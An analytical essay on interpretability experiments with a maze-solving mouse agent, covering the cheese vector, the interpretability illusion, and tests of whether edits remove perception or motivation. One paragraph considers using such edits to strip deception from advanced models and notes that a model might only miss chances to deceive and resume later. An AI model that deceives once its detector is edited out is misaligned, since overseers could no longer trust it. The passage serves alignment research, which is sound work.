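To test whether vectors from different mazes share a reusable pattern, one could take a vector from one maze, shift it across the grid, and subtract it in a maze with cheese at the new location. Moving the cheese by 11 tiles moves its position at the edited layer by 7.04 cells, so shifting the vector by seven cells would line it up almost exactly. If subtracting the shifted vector matched deleting the cheese as well as subtracting a freshly computed vector does, that would be good evidence for one. Mini and colleagues don't report an experiment with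 such a shift.

Even a reusable pattern might not represent cheese. The vector is the difference between activations for two pictures, one with cheese and one with bare floor in its place, so it also includes the loss of whatever activations bare floor produces. Since the agent never had to distinguish cheese from other yellow objects in training, anything yellow in a corridor may produce the same pattern. One could check by putting other objects on the same tile and comparing their vectors with the cheese vector.

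The narrower conclusion that Mini and colleagues drew, about seeing cheese *at a location*, fits the evidence better than calling the vector a concept.

### The interpretability illusion

An edit can have exactly the right effect on a network's output and still mislead researchers about where the network stores the information. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda called this an "interpretability illusion" in 2023. They studied edits that take the activations' component along one chosen direction and replace only that component with its value from another run. Resetting a component to its no-cheese value is the same operation.

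An example needs three activations. Let them be (1, 0, 1) with cheese and (0, 0, 0) without it, and let the score for moving toward the cheese be

$$y=2h_2+h_3$$

The first activation changes with the cheese, but the score does not depend on it. The second is always 0, so it normally has no effect on the score, although changing it would change the score a lot. Only the third carries information about the cheese to the score, which is 1 with cheese and 0 without.

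Next, we reset the component along the direction (1, 1, 0). The activations with cheese contain half a copy of this direction and those without cheese contain none, so the reset subtracts (0.5, 0.5, 0) and leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1). The score is 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0, the same as after deleting the cheese. But the edit didn't change the third activation, which carries the cheese information to the score. It canceled that activation's effect by changing the second, which the network wasn't using. The match therefore doesn't show that the direction (1, 1, 0) carries the cheese information.

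Zhengxuan Wu and co-workers replied in 2024 that the definition is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under it. They also argued that the illusions Makelov and co-workers found in practice came from how that group trained and evaluated its directions. Neither objection changes the arithmetic in the example. The two groups disagree about which explanations should count as illusions and how often real experiments go wrong in this way.

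The full cheese vector is fairly safe from this problem. In the example, the difference between the two states is (1, 0, 1). Subtracting it turns off the third activation and leaves the second unchanged, because cheese never affects the second. Also, nobody optimized the vector to produce the desired behavior, so no search could have found an unused pathway by accident.

The comparison with deletion does not provide this protection. The misleading edit and deletion both give a score of 0, so the mouse's actions would match perfectly. Detecting the difference would require comparing activations, which are (0.5, −0.5, 1) in the edited state and (0, 0, 0) in the cheese-free state.

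The full vector can still contain parts that have no influence on the mouse, like the first activation in the example.

### Activations that no picture would produce

In 2025, Satchel Grant and co-workers made the more general point that common ways of editing a network often push its activations outside their natural range. They distinguish harmless departures, which lie in directions that don't affect the behavior being studied, from "pernicious" ones, which activate pathways that are normally inactive. Goodfire's straight-line experiment shows that activations outside the natural range can produce nonsense answers.

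An interaction term may cause subtracting the cheese vector to put the activations in a state that no picture produces, but only when the mouse is away from the starting square. The edits to single channels are more suspect, since retargeting pushes one activation far above its normal range and leaves the other channels unchanged. The mouse's response shows that the later layers can use the channel to choose a destination, but it is weaker evidence of how much they rely on it at normal values.

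A close match with deletion makes some of these worries less serious and leaves others as they were:

| Worry | Does a match in action probabilities help? | A more direct test |
|---|---|---|
| The edit damages the network generally | Yes, because damage would rarely reproduce the cheese-free route | Add random vectors confined to the cheese's footprint |
| The mouse now avoids the cheese | Yes, where avoiding cheese and not detecting it require different moves | Put the cheese in the middle of a route the mouse normally takes |
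| The edit works through an unused pathway | No, because the output can be identical | Compare activations at the edited layer and after it |
| Parts of the vector do nothing | No | Subtract the parts separately |
| A maze without cheese is itself unfamiliar | No, because subtraction and deletion share the problem | Train another agent on some mazes without cheese |

If the departures were harmful, we would expect the mouse to behave strangely in some mazes. The published plots show nothing worse than mild differences in seed 7, but a departure that has no effect in the mazes examined so far could still matter in others.

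### Belief or motivation

The write-up by Mini and colleagues describes channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". A commenter on the write-up asked why the channel didn't simply encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is, since moving the cheese would most obviously change that belief.

Grietzer's main reason was that different channels seem to start different computations. Channels 42 and 88 both encode the cheese's location, but they appear to make the mouse more likely to pursue it under slightly different conditions. He compared each channel to a perceptual gate that leads to its own cheese-seeking computation.

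Turner added that changing the agent's belief about the cheese's location is part of changing its motivation. He uses "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean a part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to a place in the maze. If there is cheese, that place is the cheese's location. He argued that any motivation must consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation, so it is unsurprising that one of them just records a location.

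The commenter agreed that motivations reduce to simple parts and that editing a belief can redirect the agent, but doubted that such edits would reliably control a smarter agent with complicated plans. Changing what that agent believes could have all sorts of effects, whereas changing its values might get it to do something as general as putting the red balls in the blue basket. Turner agreed. He said he was mainly interested in how training produces motivations, and didn't expect retargeting to be a practical way to control very advanced AI.

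Much of the disagreement was therefore about what to call the channel, and the evidence favors the commenter. Channel 55 tracks the cheese's position in the picture, but the mouse often doesn't go to the cheese. In one maze (seed 59,195), the mouse is only three tiles north of the cheese but heads for the top-right corner. In another pair of mazes, it takes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner but not a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner. Something after the channel must determine whether the mouse goes to the cheese, so it's more natural to call the channel an input to the motivation. Elsewhere, the write-up also calls the channels "inputs to goal-oriented circuits".

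Grietzer's point about gates is good, but some of his examples support it better than others. Editing channel 42 affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, as one would expect from a gate to a more specialized computation. But editing channel 88 has an effect very similar to editing channel 55. And even if several computations lead the mouse to the cheese, they could all share one belief about where it is.

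Mini and colleagues speculate that a simple approach might remove deception from sophisticated models, though they conclude "Probably not. But maybe." If such an edit worked as the cheese vector seems to, the model might only fail to detect an opportunity to deceive, and it could deceive again once it detected one in some other way. Researchers would also lack a good baseline, because nobody knows what to delete from a conversation to remove only the deception.

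### A blind mouse and an indifferent one

Two mice could have identical action probabilities on every square even if one can't detect cheese and the other represents exactly where it is but has no tendency to go there. Removing a perception should produce the first mouse, and removing a goal should produce the second. Arrow plots can't distinguish them, so other evidence is needed.

Reading the cheese's location from activations after the edited layer can help test whether the edit made the mouse blind to the cheese or only indifferent to it. A classifier trained on unedited activations should still find the cheese if the mouse is indifferent, but if the mouse is blind, the classifier should do no better than it does on a picture without cheese. This classifier could miss information that the edit has left in a different form, so one should also train a new classifier on the edited activations,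 using mazes with cheese in many places.

The network's second output, its estimate of future reward, is another test. If the subtraction makes the mouse blind to the cheese, this estimate should be the same as after deleting the cheese. If the estimate changes with the cheese's location, some information about the cheese still reaches the end of the network. A low estimate is harder to interpret, because a mouse that sees the cheese but is indifferent to it should also have a low estimate if it correctly predicts that it will walk past.

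The most convincing test would use a task where the agent has reason both to seek cheese and to avoid it. Researchers could train a new agent on mazes where cheese earns a reward if the walls are gray and a penalty if they are green, with loops that let the mouse go around the cheese. They would then compute a cheese vector in a gray maze and subtract it from the agent's activations in a green maze with cheese in the same place. The mouse would still avoid the cheese if the subtraction had removed only the goal of getting it, but would run into it if the subtraction had left the mouse unable to detect cheese.

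(The result could be ambiguous if the network represented good and bad cheese separately at the edited layer. The vector from the gray maze might then remove only the good kind. It would help to compute a vector in the green maze as well and see how much the two have in common.)

For the existing agent on the starting square, no experiment is needed because subtraction exactly matches deletion there. The estimate of future reward is therefore the same, and no classifier could find the cheese in any later activations. On other squares, some information about the cheese may remain because of the interaction term.

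If subtracting the cheese concept has the same effects as deleting the cheese, that is evidence against the claim that subtraction removes the mouse's goal and leaves its perception intact. Deletion leaves no cheese to perceive, so the more closely subtraction reproduces the effects of deletion, the more it resembles making the mouse unable to see the cheese. An edit that removed only the goal should match deletion in the mouse's choice of route but differ from it in the activations that register the cheese.

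Turner could reasonably answer that blinding the mouse to the cheese is one way of disabling its motivation, and that this agent has no other known use for the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues point out that the network could have used the cheese to work out where the top right was, in which case giving it conflicting cheese locations might have disrupted its navigation. Retargeting didn't seem to do this. If the network uses the location only to seek cheese, the mouse will behave the same way whether it loses the perception or the goal.

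An edit nearer the end of the network could better separate the mouse's information from what the mouse does with it. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* tested zeroing channel 121 in the last convolutional layer. This weakened a tendency to go up but left the earlier layers' detection of the cheese untouched. A tendency to go up falls well short of a goal, but it is closer to what the mouse does with its information than to the information itself.
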